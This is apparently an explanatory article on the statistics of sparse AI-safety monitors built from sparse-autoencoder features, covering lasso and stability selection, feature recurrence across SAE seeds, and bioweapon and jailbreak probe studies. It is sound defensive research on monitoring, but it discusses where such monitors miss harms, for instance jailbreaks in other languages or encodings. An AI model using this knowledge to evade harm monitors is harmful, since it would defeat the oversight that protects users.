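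*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), an earlier paper by the same authors, gives the proof for the lasso, which relies on duplicated features. If every feature in a training set has an exact copy, moving weight from a feature to its copy changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the lasso has no basis for choosing between them. The proof then adds one example with a label of zero, on which all the original features are zero but the copies are not. A model that uses only the originals fits this example perfectly. Without the example, a model that uses only the copies is just as good. The two models agree on all the other training data, but their predictions on the added example can differ by as much as the worst error the lasso could make there. Adding more data doesn't reduce this worst case.

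Ridge regression avoids the problem by splitting weight equally between a feature and its copy, because an equal split minimizes the sum of squared weights. As a result, removing one of $n$ examples has an effect of order $1/n$.

The theorem describes the worst possible dataset and the worst possible input, so it does not imply that every lasso monitor is erratic. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* gives conditions under which the lasso is robust to small changes in the data. But the construction in the proof resembles a real risk with SAE features. Two features may fire on the same training prompts and differ only on a new kind of input, such as a jailbreak in another language. A handful of examples might then determine which feature the monitor uses, and nothing in the training data would show that the choice mattered. Repeating the selection on many random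 subsamples and counting how often each feature appears can expose such arbitrary choices.

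## What does stability selection guarantee?

Stability selection turns this kind of repetition into a method with an error bound. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) introduced it in *Stability Selection*, partly because the features the lasso selects depend heavily on a penalty that is hard to set. The method works with any selection procedure, but most of their results concern the lasso.

### The algorithm

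1. Draw a random half of the training examples, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half, lowering the penalty until $q$ features have entered, and record which ones they are.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
4. Compute each feature's selection frequency, the share of halves in which the lasso chose it.
5. Keep every feature whose frequency is at least a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

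Stability selection outputs only a list of features, so a team still has to fit the monitor's weights. When there are more features than examples, 100 runs on half the data take about 25 times as much computing as one run on all of it, or three times as much as ten-fold cross-validation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated stability selection on measurements of 4,088 genes in a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They left six genes intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, so that those genes could no longer predict vitamin production. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six intact genes above every shuffled one.

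### The bound on false selections

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant features that the method keeps, and $p$ the total number of features. Under two assumptions, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

where $q$ is the average number of features selected per run.

The proof considers splits of the data into two halves with no examples in common. The assumptions imply that the lasso picks any given irrelevant feature on one half with probability at most $q/p$. The halves are independent, so it picks the feature on both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. If the feature reaches a frequency of $\pi$, the lasso misses it on at most a share $1-\pi$ of the first halves and the same share of the second halves, so it picks the feature on both halves in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the splits. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity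 can far exceed its average, shows that the feature reaches this frequency with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant features gives the bound.

For a dictionary of 16,384 features, the expected number of false selections is at most:

| Features per run ($q$) | $\pi = 0.9$ | $\pi = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 1.25 | 5.0 |

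With $q = 20$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the chance of keeping even one irrelevant feature is at most 3%. But a small $q$ also limits how many features the method can find. The selection frequencies add up to $q$, so at most $q/\pi$ features can pass, which is 22 here. In *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) advise setting $q$ high enough that every relevant feature can be selected.

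The bound also depends on which features a team counts in $p$. It falls as $p$ grows, but a feature that never fires on the training prompts can't be selected and shouldn't count. If only 4,000 of the 16,384 features ever fire, the bound for $q = 128$ and $\pi = 0.9$ rises from 1.25 to about 5. With very few candidates, the bound is useless. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies the method to models of nucleotide sequences, notes that with around ten candidates the bound can exceed the number of candidates.

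As with cross-validation, a team that first shortlists features by their class means should repeat the shortlisting inside every half, not once on the full dataset. Then $p$ is still the number of features before shortlisting.

### What does "false" mean here?

A false selection is a feature whose true weight is zero in a linear model of the training labels. The bound therefore applies to predicting those labels on prompts like the ones the team collected, not to detecting harm itself. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found would count as a correct selection, because it did predict their labels. The bound also doesn't cover harms that the monitor misses, so even an empty list of features would satisfy it.

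One assumption behind the guarantee is that the selection procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The other is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, which roughly means that the lasso is equally likely to pick any of them. For instance, Hofner and colleagues explain that every irrelevant feature should have the same correlation with the relevant ones.

SAE features almost certainly violate this assumption, because they fire at very different rates and some are much more closely related to the relevant features than others. In the earlier three-feature example with a correlation of 0.6, the lasso would select the irrelevant military-manuals feature on nearly every half, because the correlation that causes the error is present in every half. The feature's selection frequency would be close to 1 regardless of the bound, so subsampling wouldn't expose the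 error.

The bound may still hold when exchangeability fails. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated outcomes on two real biological datasets so that they knew which variables were relevant. With $\pi = 0.6$ and a bound of 2.5, the number of false selections stayed well controlled, and stability selection found almost as many relevant variables as the cross-validated lasso. However, they chose the relevant variables at random and used at most 12. Relevant and irrelevant features are probably closely related more often in a dictionary full of overlapping and nested concepts.

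### The randomised lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed a change to the lasso that can remove features like the one for military manuals. The randomised lasso gives every feature its own random penalty on each run, replacing the usual penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{W_j}$$

where each $W_j$ is a random number between $\alpha$ and 1. One run with random penalties is of little use, but the selection frequencies over many runs are informative.

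The three-feature example shows why. With random penalties, the irrelevant third feature stays out when

$$c\left(\frac{1}{W_1} + \frac{1}{W_2}\right) \le \frac{1}{W_3}$$

When every $W$ is 1, this is the ordinary lasso's condition, which fails at $c = 0.6$. Now suppose each $W$ is either 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The condition holds for three of the eight combinations, so the irrelevant feature enters in 62.5% of runs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the two relevant features enter every time. A threshold of 0.9 therefore removes the irrelevant feature, but a threshold of 0.6 would keep it.

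Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same pattern in a simulation with 200 examples and 200 features. When the correlation was above 0.5, the lasso always included the irrelevant third feature. The randomised lasso selected it much less often than the two relevant features.

Stability selection with the randomised lasso can provably recover exactly the relevant features as the data grow, even if the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof requires that the relevant features have large enough weights and that no feature in a moderately sized group is nearly a linear combination of the others. The second condition fails when two features are exact duplicates.

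The theorem's constants are also far from practical values. With 20 relevant features, it requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.04, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend 0.2 to 0.8. It guarantees selection only for features with true weights above roughly 27 times the penalty. The theorem is a good reason to try random penalties, but it wouldn't certify the feature list of any realistic monitor.

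### Complementary pairs

In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) removed both assumptions behind the bound. Their method splits the data at random into two halves and runs the lasso on each, typically repeating this for 50 random splits. The main change is that a feature counts as an error if the lasso would select it from a fresh dataset of half the size with probability at most $q/p$, the rate for a random pick, whether or not the feature is truly irrelevant.

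The expected number of errors is again at most $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$, so the figures in the table still apply. The bound now holds for any selection procedure, any correlations between features, and any number of pairs, even one.

This definition of an error is narrow. With $q = 50$ and 16,384 features, it covers only features that the lasso would select less than about 0.3% of the time. An inequality from the proof is more informative. If the lasso would select a feature from a fresh half-size dataset with probability $r$, the chance that the feature passes the threshold is at most

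$$\frac{r^2}{2\pi - 1}$$

At $\pi = 0.9$, a feature with $r = 10\%$ has at most a 1.25% chance of passing, and one with $r = 50\%$ has at most a 31% chance. So the method offers a guarantee of repeatability, provided the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones.

This guarantee does not protect against an irrelevant feature that the lasso selects consistently, because such a feature no longer counts as an error. Hofner and colleagues argue that it is hard to think of such a feature as noise. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the labels, but less reassuring if a reviewer will read the list of selected features as an account of what makes a prompt harmful. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), who generalise the bound in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, acknowledge that this approach relies on the underlying method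 selecting relevant features more often than irrelevant ones.

The selection frequencies also come from fitting the lasso to only half the data at a time. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found in simulations that they can be biased estimates of how often the lasso would select each feature when fit to the full dataset. A frequency of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a monitor trained on all the data would have a 70% chance of using that feature.

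### How duplicates split the vote

Stability selection's main statistical weakness is that it can discard the most useful information in the dataset. Suppose a dictionary has two nearly identical weapons features, A and B, and a weaker feature for fiction. On each random half of the data, the lasso selects whichever weapons feature fits slightly better, so A and B can each be selected too rarely to be kept, while the fiction feature is kept.

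| Feature | Selection frequency | Result at $\pi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons A | 0.50 | Dropped |
| Weapons B | 0.50 | Dropped |
| Fiction | 0.95 | Kept |

The lasso selected a weapons feature every time, but it split its selections between two copies, so neither reached the threshold and the final monitor has no weapons feature. Lowering the threshold $\pi$ to 0.5 would let both in, but the bound on expected false selections divides by $2\pi - 1$, which would then be zero, making the bound infinite. With three copies, each would be selected only about a third of the time, so even a threshold of 0.5 would exclude them all.

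*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves that stability selection can rank a weaker feature above two better predictors that are near-copies of each other. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on a hidden signal and on a weaker feature that researchers can observe directly. They can observe the hidden signal only through two near-copies of it, each with a little noise added. If each run stops after selecting two features, then as the data grow, the selection frequency approaches 1/2 for each near-copy and 1 for the weaker feature, even though either near-copy would be the better predictor on its own.

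They also simulated 200 examples with ten near-copies of a strong signal, ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. The near-copies were selected less often than many of the weaker features. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted new data worse than the plain lasso did.

Increasing $q$ can reduce the problem, since a lasso that runs for longer may select both copies, but it also weakens the bound. The randomised lasso can make the problem worse. If one copy fits the data slightly better, an ordinary lasso might select it consistently, whereas random penalties will often make the lasso select the other.

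Because of feature splitting, SAE dictionaries, especially wide ones, are likely to contain many such near-copies. A low selection frequency may therefore mean either that a feature is useless or that it has a near-copy. Counting how often the lasso picks at least one feature from a group of near-copies can distinguish the two cases, but this requires defining the groups first.

### How many relevant features does it miss?

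Even without duplicates, stability selection tends to miss relevant features. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compared it with six other regression methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios with 100 to 300 examples and 500 to 4,000 features. When the features were independent and finding every relevant one was too hard, stability selection usually had the highest precision (the share of selected features that are relevant) but found the fewest relevant features. Its advantage in precision shrank when features were correlated and largely disappeared when the signal was weak.

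Those runs had no explicit limit on false selections. Wang and colleagues then tried various limits on problems with 200 examples and 1,000 features. When 20 features were relevant, the strictest settings (a threshold of 0.9, at most one expected false selection and subsamples of 40%) missed most of them. In these tests, overly strict settings did more harm than overly lenient ones.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann reported better results. In their simulations, stability selection found at least as many relevant features as the lasso before making a mistake, except when features were independent, where the two methods were about equal. But they tested how well selection frequencies rank the features, without applying a threshold. The two studies are compatible if the ranking is good but a strict threshold then excludes many of the ranked features.

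The loss can leave a classifier no better than one that always predicts the same class. Shah and Samworth used 1,908 gene measurements to distinguish colon tumours from normal tissue, with 50 training samples. Calling every sample a tumour gave an error rate of 33.3%. With $q = 12$ and at most 0.1 expected selection errors, the basic bound required such a high threshold that the method selected practically no genes, and the classifier did not improve on that rate. A tighter bound, which assumes a certain shape for the distribution of selection frequencies, allowed a lower threshold. With it, the method selected about one gene on average and reduced the error rate by 12.8 percentage points.

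Werner (2022) likewise found, in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, that strict error control on noisy data could select no features at all, and that irrelevant features could be selected more often than relevant ones. Werner instead chooses the threshold by testing the resulting models on held-out data, which prioritizes prediction over avoiding false selections.

Stability selection also makes it harder to select features for rare harms, because each run uses only half the data. By the earlier estimate, a feature that fires only on harmful prompts must fire on about 20 of them before a lasso with a suitably high penalty selects it. Stability selection needs 20 such prompts in at least 90% of the random halves, so the full dataset must contain about 48. Larger subsamples would help, but Hofner and colleagues point out that the bound depends on using halves. Beinrucker and colleagues extend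 the bound to thirds, quarters and smaller fractions, but these would leave even fewer examples of a rare harm in each run.

### Has anyone tried it on SAE probes?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied stability selection to probes on SAE features. All the evidence on its performance comes from simulations and from other fields, mainly genetics, where the variables are rarely as sparse as SAE features.

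The closest work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), uses Model-X knockoffs, a different method with an error guarantee. This method pairs every feature with an artificial decoy that has the same correlations as the real features but carries no extra information about the label. It keeps only features that clearly outperform their decoys, which limits the expected share of false selections, whereas stability selection limits their number. The guarantee depends on decoys that accurately match the joint distribution of the features, which is difficult to achieve for thousands of mostly inactive features.

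*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) comes closer to stability selection. It shortlists between 16 and 256 SAE features by their difference in class means, fits L1-penalised logistic regressions, and ranks each feature by its median position across the fits. This favours features that stay important as the shortlist size changes, but the method sets no frequency threshold and gives no error bound.

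Detection scores may give teams little reason to go beyond an L1 penalty. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an L1 penalty for probes on SAE features and found no difference in performance between penalty types.

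## Do the same features come back with new data, new seeds or a new dictionary?

The features in a sparse monitor could change if a team collects different labelled prompts, retrains the SAE from a different random seed, chooses a larger dictionary or other training text, or has to switch to an updated language model. Stability selection tests only the effect of the prompts. It uses one fixed dictionary, so a feature that the lasso selects in every subsample might have no counterpart in the next SAE.

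| What changes | What stays the same | Does subsampling the prompts test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of labelled prompts | SAE and language model | Yes |
| The SAE's seed, which sets its random starting weights | Prompts, SAE design, SAE training data and language model | No |
| The dictionary's size, type or training data | Prompts and language model | No |
| The language model | Prompts | No |

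### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index measures how far two selections $A$ and $B$ agree. It divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If two 20-feature selections share 12 features, they contain 28 different features between them, so $J = 12/28 = 0.43$. This is lower than the 60% of each list that is shared, because the denominator counts the unshared features from both lists.

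Two random selections of 20 features from 16,384 would share only $20 \times 20 / 16{,}384 \approx 0.02$ features on average. Two lists with just two features in common would therefore overlap far more than expected by chance, even though $J$ would be only 0.05. This makes above-chance overlap very weak evidence that a team would get the same explanation twice.

How a team draws its samples also affects the score. Two random halves drawn independently from one dataset share about half their prompts, which makes the selections look more repeatable than they would be on new prompts. Splitting the data into non-overlapping halves avoids this. The index also counts near-copies as entirely different features. If the eight remaining features in one list were near-copies of the eight in the other, $J$ would still be 0.43, even though the two monitors would behave almost identically.

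The index needs an extra step when the features come from different dictionaries, because feature 812 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 812 in another. Researchers first match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They usually count a match at 0.7 or above, which means an angle of up to about 45 degrees. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore well above chance, but the two matched features can still differ.

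### How many features survive a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their starting weights different. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. When they trained nine of these Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

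Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. The closest feature to it in the second SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). The average feature recurred in roughly 75% of runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a dictionary one-eighth the size.

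If a monitor's 20 features were typical of their dictionary, about 15 would have a counterpart in another of the GPT-2 SAEs, but only about six in another of the Llama SAEs. If the selection method always chose the counterpart where one existed, the Jaccard index after matching would be $15/25 = 0.60$ for GPT-2 and $6/34 = 0.18$ for Llama. In practice it would probably be lower, since the method might choose a different feature instead of the counterpart.

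However, a monitor's features may not be typical, because the features that a ranking selects can be much less repeatable than the dictionary as a whole. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by how much worse the language model predicts text when each one is removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is a single direction that accounts for up to 99.9% of the variation in some models' activations. Each SAE rebuilds this direction from a different set of features. Leaving out the features that point partly along it, at most 4% of those in use, raised the share of top-50 features with a match to between 77.5% and 96%. A monitor may avoid this problem because it ranks features by how well they predict harm.

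Very small dictionaries are more consistent across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched between runs, with an average cosine of 0.886. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries share more of their features between seeds. But 15 categories are probably too few to separate bioweapons from chemistry homework, so shrinking the dictionary is unlikely to solve the problem for a harm monitor.

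Most of these experiments probably understate the variation a team would see if it retrained its SAE from scratch, because the team might well change the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose kept that order the same in every run, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also kept it fixed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and note that this likely makes features easier to match.

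Researchers can't use Gemma Scope, the SAE collection behind many published probes, to test whether the same features come back with a new seed. The team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

### Which features fail to recur?

The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment were rarer and shallower than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

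Unstable features also had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured how much this damaged the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in firing rates, but removing the stable features still did far more damage.

This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a concept such as violence seems more likely to have a stable feature than a fragment of a word does. But features with small effects on general text could still have large effects on detecting a rare harm. A feature for one nerve agent would hardly ever fire, so removing it would barely change GPT-2's average performance, yet it might be the only feature that detects a particular harmful request.

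A readable description is not a reliable sign that a feature will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the SAE features were stable, but many still scored well in automatic tests of whether their descriptions predicted when they fired.

Predicting which features are unstable from a single training run takes less compute than training several SAEs and comparing them. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs on a small model, Pythia 70M, and found that 64% of features had a match in both other runs. How often a feature fires was a weak predictor of whether it would have a match, with an AUROC of 0.61. The best single predictor was the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, with an AUROC of 0.82. Combining six such statistics raised the AUROC to 0.87.

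Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more likely to recur, although they had expected a crowded region to leave each SAE more freedom in placing its features. To check that features in crowded regions weren't matching unrelated neighbours by accident, they compared the tokens on which matched features fired. The median correlation was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so matched features did respond to the same text. A predictor trained on Pythia 70M also worked on GPT-2, with an AUROC of 0.77, after they rescaled its inputs. They tested it only on small models and TopK SAEs, so a team using a JumpReLU dictionary for a large model would have to check it first.

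### Different features can span the same space

An unstable feature can disappear without any loss of information. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular feature directions of length 1, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. A second SAE, trained from another seed, has these instead:

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3)$$

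The new directions are also perpendicular and of length 1. The highest cosine between any old direction and any new one is 2/3, just below the usual threshold, so a researcher would report that none of the three features recurred. Yet the two sets span exactly the same three-dimensional space, and

$$b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = a_1 + a_2 + a_3$$

A probe that weights its three features equally therefore points in the same direction whichever SAE it uses. The two probes would be nearly interchangeable even though the Jaccard index after matching is zero. They wouldn't agree exactly, because a real SAE sets negative feature values to zero.

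Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the directions that best summarised them in one SAE also summarised the unstable features of other SAEs well. They reproduced the effect in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this is one way instability can arise and may not explain every unstable feature.

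The example also suggests that a new seed can degrade probes with very few features the most. If harm lay exactly along $a_1$, a one-feature probe on the first SAE would be ideal. The best one-feature probe on the second SAE would have a cosine of only 2/3 with $a_1$, and a team would need all three new features to recover $a_1$.

### New sizes, types and training data

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained with different seeds share fewer features when they are larger or have more features active per token, and more when they are trained for longer. When dictionaries differ in size, one feature in the smaller can split into several in the larger (feature splitting), which can make one-to-one matching impossible.

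The type of SAE matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. Three with similar sparsity show the trade-off between stability and the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
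| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty had the most repeatable features and the worst reconstruction. A team that chose one for its stability would lose more of the information in the activations, and a monitor might need some of that information.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

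An SAE trained on little data can learn almost entirely different features from one trained on much more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. For a BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens) on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

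Agreement looks much higher under a looser definition of a match. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 67% of features, but most of these pairs pointed in quite different directions. In one pair with a moderate cosine, from an SAE with an L1 penalty, the 5-million-token feature fired on medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code. A reviewer who used the first feature's description for the second would be badly misled.

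### A pooled dictionary of recurring features

Since many features do recur, a team could build its dictionary from those. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this in four steps:

1. Collect the features of several SAEs trained from different seeds.
2. Remove near-duplicates, meaning features whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature recurs across seeds.
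4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most recurrent features and train it briefly.

The resulting SAE had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It also performed competitively on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Building it required only a modest number of source SAEs. However, the brief training at the end made some features less recurrent again.

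The pool is attractive for a harm monitor because it removes features that appear only by chance in one seed before the lasso can choose them. It may also remove some spurious features, since unstable features more often track punctuation and word fragments. It won't remove them all, since Paulo and Belrose matched a feature for percent signs across two seeds. The pool could also drop features for rare harms, because unstable features fire less often. It is still unclear whether two teams that each built a pooled dictionary would end up with the same harm features.

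### What happens when the language model changes?

There is very little evidence on how model updates affect the features. Further training changes the activations that the SAE takes as input. If a team keeps its old SAE, the list of features stays the same, but each one may respond to different text. If it trains a new SAE, both the new model and the new seed would affect which features it finds.

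Earlier work that Lim and colleagues cite found that SAE features span similar spaces across language models, especially in the middle layers. But as the three-feature example shows, different features can span similar spaces. Lim and colleagues' own transfer from Pythia to GPT-2 predicted which features would recur among GPT-2's SAEs, but it didn't show that GPT-2 has the same features as Pythia.

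### Stable accuracy and stable explanations

A monitor can keep almost the same accuracy with a new dictionary while relying on different features. The best evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who tested probes that use only the single best feature for each task. The probes' accuracy stayed broadly close to that of the reference SAE, trained on 500 million tokens, even for SAEs that shared few features with it. For an SAE with an L1 penalty and about 16,000 features, accuracy was 75.6% after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 80.5% for the reference. With a slightly stronger penalty, the figures were 79.1% and 80.8%. The researchers chose the best feature separately for each SAE, so the results show that each SAE had a feature that worked, but not that it was the same feature.

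Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, found a similar contrast in synthetic data with known true features. They counted a true feature as recovered if the SAE had a direction close enough to it. Across three seeds, 55% of the true features were recovered with some seeds but not others, while the average closeness over all features changed by at most 0.0054. A stable average can therefore hide changes in many individual features, at least in small artificial dictionaries.

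Ordinary probes on real language models are harder to judge, because researchers rarely publish how results vary between seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* fits probes with 1, 20 and 100 features to SAEs from five seeds, for eight language models and four text-classification tasks. It reports only the average accuracy over the seeds, with confidence intervals that reflect only the choice of test examples, so readers can't tell how much accuracy varied between seeds or whether the five probes chose matching features.

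The same experiment does show that probes can stay about as accurate on average when the dictionary changes. The researchers retrained the SAEs after removing the dominant direction from the activations. For 20-feature probes, average accuracy over the four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model, although changes on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1.

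*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds for probes with one and five features, but the score is an average over 113 tasks. A monitor has to detect one kind of harm, and its accuracy could vary much more from seed to seed than that average, because averaging can hide larger swings on individual tasks.

There is also evidence that accuracy can drop when an SAE is retrained. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), researchers trained ten SAEs with different seeds for each configuration and measured how well their features picked out known concepts. The seed could substantially change even the best single feature's score, as we would expect for a one-feature probe from the three-feature example. A team that retrains its SAE should therefore remeasure the monitor's recall and false-positive rate and reset the threshold.

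The list of features needs a new review even if those numbers hold up. For example, a reviewer might approve a monitor because its features fire on firearms, injuries and step-by-step instructions. After the team retrains the SAE, a new monitor might have the same accuracy but use features for military equipment, violent crime and recipes. The team can't tell from the first approval whether the recipe feature will flag cooking questions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that a description of an unstable feature from one run need not apply to another.

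Seed dependence matters less for explaining a monitor that is already running. Its dictionary is fixed, so a reviewer can examine the exact features it uses to compute its score, even if another seed would have produced different ones. But those features are weak evidence about how the language model itself represents harm, because an equally good SAE might have divided the same information differently. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should report how consistent features are between training runs, alongside the usual measures of reconstruction. This would at least help users judge how far to trust claims about the model's representations.

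### Has anyone measured overlap in safety probes?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report how much the selected features overlap when a team refits a sparse harm probe on new prompts or a new SAE. Some related measurements exist, but each varies something else.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares two ways of ranking the 16,384 features of one SAE for a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B has followed an instruction to answer deceptively. One ranking uses the geometry of the probe, and the other uses the gradients of the model. The two top-16 lists share two features (Jaccard index 0.07), and the two top-200 lists share 22 (0.06). Both overlaps are well above chance but very low. Because the rankings measure different things, they could disagree this much even if each one were perfectly repeatable. But the result shows that a list of deception features depends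 heavily on how a team defines importance.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* studies harmful-prompt probes by changing the wording of the prompts while keeping the SAE and the probe fixed. It identifies features whose values shift in the same direction each time someone adds irrelevant context or reformats a request. This helps find weaknesses in one finished monitor, but it doesn't show whether a second monitor would use the same features.

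In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) comes closer to testing a new sample of probe data. He kept each SAE fixed and repeated standard benchmarks with new random seeds. One version of sparse probing was the most reliable of the benchmarks he tested, though it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. He measured whether the scores were repeatable, but a probe could reach the same score each time with different features.

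The missing experiment would be simple. A team could fit its probe on two non-overlapping halves of the prompts, repeat this for SAEs trained from several seeds, and report the Jaccard index alongside recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Comparing the halves requires only a released dictionary and some extra computing. Comparing seeds takes more computing because a collection such as Gemma Scope offers only one seed, so the team would have to train its own SAEs.

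## Do sparse probes detect harm as well as dense probes?

Sparse probes detect harm less well than dense probes in most direct comparisons, although the gap can be very small on prompts that resemble the training data. The studies that favour SAE features mostly let the classifier use the whole dictionary, or a thousand features from it, so they are only weak evidence for a monitor built on ten features.

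### Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on either SAE features or raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They trained the classifiers on machine-written prompts and tested them on several other sets, including a human-written one. They ran the comparison on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with a million features for the latter. Both models' SAEs were trained with extra biology text.

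With maximum pooling, features performed as well as or slightly better than raw activations on the machine-written test sets. On human-written prompts, raw activations performed slightly better for Sonnet. Features had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or into encodings such as base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activation classifier.

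Bricken and colleagues tuned the winning classifier's L1 penalty for accuracy, so it could use more than a handful of features. The small classifiers in their study were decision trees five questions deep, which detected harm less well than logistic regression. But trees trained on features beat trees trained on raw activations, as we would expect if a single feature is more meaningful than a single activation coordinate.

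Classifiers trained on features also did worse than those trained on raw activations in a Sonnet run that used only the last token. The gap closed when the researchers trained a separate classifier on what the SAE failed to reconstruct (the residual) and gave its predicted probability to the feature classifier as an extra input. They suspect that the L1 penalty used to train the SAE shrinks feature values, which leaves part of every feature in the residual. If so, the residual may have helped by supplying weaker copies of known features rather than concepts the SAE had missed.

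### Google DeepMind's test on unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues chose a task where they expected sparse probes to do well. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests inside some jailbreaks and tested them on other jailbreaks.

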